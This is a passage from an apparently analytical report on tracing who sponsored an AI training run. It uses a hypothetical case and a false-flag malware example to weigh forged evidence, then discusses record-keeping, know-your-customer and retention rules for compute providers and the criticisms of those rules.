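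The researchers looked again after finding inconsistencies at an affected site in South Korea. They checked each feature by hand and found that the traces didn't fit the code. Somebody had forged them to match Lazarus. The forger had also failed to copy the group's habits. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports that Lazarus had always protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas the password here was "123". CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, from a NATO-affiliated cyber-defence centre, describes layers of false clues that pointed to several culprits. Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence.

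The same thing could happen with a training run. Usernames in code, email addresses and the hardware pattern in a model's starting weights are fairly easy to fake. An investigator should be particularly careful with a trace that seems conclusive on its own.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody planted a given record, whether or not Tavrin was the sponsor. A record that would otherwise favour Tavrin by 1,000 to 1 then favours it by only about 20 to 1, because planting is the main reason such a record would exist if Tavrin wasn't the sponsor. Weaker evidence loses much less. A record that would turn up 60% of the time if Tavrin was the sponsor, and 20% of the time if it wasn't, falls from 3 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. Three such records together favour Tavrin by about 17 to 1, provided that one forger couldn't have planted them all. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability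 in criminal investigations, makes the same general point.

To frame Tavrin convincingly, a forger with an identity card would also have had to break into Tavrin's bank account and its network, and then somehow get Tavrin to use the model. The transfer to Ansel came from an account that Tavrin has used for years to pay its staff. The storage company's logs show that people on Tavrin's office network downloaded the weights, and Tavrin began selling a service built on the model three weeks before the anonymous release.

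The investigator can now report with high confidence that Tavrin paid for the run and received the weights. The evidence that Tavrin directed the run is weaker, because it still depends partly on an administrator account opened with a false card. The report should state these three conclusions separately.

### A minimum record set

The investigator was lucky to find all this. Five records, kept as a matter of routine, would cover most of the four links:

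| Record | Who would write it | Entry for Tavrin's run |
|---|---|---|
| Signed allocation log, tied to chip serial numbers | Each company that rents out chips | 64 servers, assigned to the reseller and then to Ansel, with dates |
| Declaration of the tenant's own customer | Each tenant | Ansel names Tavrin or signs a false statement |
| Payment origin | Tenant, with confirmation from its bank | Tavrin's transfer to Ansel |
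| Administrator access | Whoever runs the accounts | The engineer who could start and stop the job |
| Destination of checkpoints | Whoever runs the network | The storage account that received 60 gigabytes |

Ansel's declaration has to cover anyone Ansel is working for, not only companies that rent its chips. The records also don't show who gave the engineers their instructions. Establishing that usually requires messages or a witness.

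Published proposals cover parts of the set. The closest is in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which proposes "compute provisioning audits", in which a cloud company links its allocation logs, bills and usage readings to each customer's identifier. The company estimates how much computing each customer used, checks the total against the hours billed, and reports to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. But Tavrin's run would appear under the reseller's name in the neocloud's report.

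Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They acknowledge that most of their methods rely partly on documents the chip owner supplies. There is no system yet for accrediting the auditors.

The scheme in Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* would come closer to identifying a sponsor. Providers might have to collect information on beneficial owners and, where relevant, on anyone who sublets the computing. They would also watch for unclear funding and large data flows to or from a country of concern.

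US rules already require something similar in one narrow case, exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Under a January 2026 policy from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the buyer must check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is located there.

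### Who should hold the records

If a dishonest reseller holds the only copy of its records, it can rewrite them when an inquiry begins. A central government database would prevent that, but would meet the same objections as a government chip registry. It would be better for each company to keep its own files and deposit a daily hash of them with an outside body. The hash reveals nothing about the customers, and a file that was changed later would no longer match it.

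Companies can also chain the entries, so that each one includes a hash of the entry before it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger built this way, but says the ledger shows only that the records are intact, not that the training happened as stated. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that signs a record of each training job, including hashes that a third party can check. The prototype so far handles only fairly simple models for tables and images. Neither method would stop Ansel from entering a false customer on the first day.

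A small set of records takes little storage. A signed line for every chip-hour of Tavrin's reservation would come to 258,048 lines, or about 50 megabytes at 200 bytes each. Current default retention periods can be much shorter than an investigation. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its standard abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google keeps its for 90, although those logs cover requests to finished models rather than chip rentals.

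BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule on cloud customers, would have required providers to keep identity records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, according to Arnold & Porter (2024). Two years could be barely enough. If a model appears nine months after training, the investigator takes three months to find the neocloud, and a treaty request takes another ten, 22 months will have passed. Five years would be safer and would match the usual period for US export records.

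The set of records would reveal who is training models, when and on what scale, so access to it needs limits. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests giving regulators general usage figures on request and keeping the details confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. Under a sealed system, the detailed records would stay encrypted until a court allowed an investigator to open the entries for particular servers and dates.

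Tenants would also want to know who had looked at their records. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an AI service that records each disclosure to the provider in a log the user can see. In a test, the log matched what the provider received. A version for chip rental would have to delay notifying the tenant during a criminal inquiry, since immediate notice would warn the suspect.

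An operator might also want to clear itself without disclosing its files. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes privacy-preserving receipts for every job. If the receipts account for a site's full capacity and none is for a large training run, the operator has shown that no such run took place there. This works only if the hardware can produce trustworthy receipts.

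### Cost and the critics

The strongest published criticism concerns the 2024 proposal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud companies, data centres and web hosts, argued that providers can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. It also disputed the government's estimate that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. A survey of banks had found that their reviews took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500 each.

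The checks would add little to the cost of a large order. Three at $4,500 each, one by each company that rents out the chips in Tavrin's chain, would add about 2% to Ansel's $645,000 bill. The delay would matter more, because a 210-day review would last ten times as long as the reservation. A company could avoid most of that delay by having its ownership checked once and reusing the result for each order. The rules could apply to every tenant above a certain number of linked chips, whatever its nationality. Few customers rent hundreds of linked chips, so this would answer the complaint about checking everyone.

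The coalition also cited a presidential advisory committee, which concluded that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. That is a serious objection to checks aimed at hackers, who may need only one cheap server and can abandon it in a day. It is a weaker objection to checks aimed at a developer that needs 512 linked chips for three weeks and has to pay for them.

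Splitting a run among providers is harder to deal with. To catch it, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform for sharing information, like those banks use against fraud. But Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so an outside body might have to compare the records. Providers' bills also don't cover computing that a company does on its own premises, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out.

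The rules also need enforcement. Egan and Heim note that American regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Most computing resellers probably wouldn't take record-keeping requirements seriously until there was a similar case in their industry.
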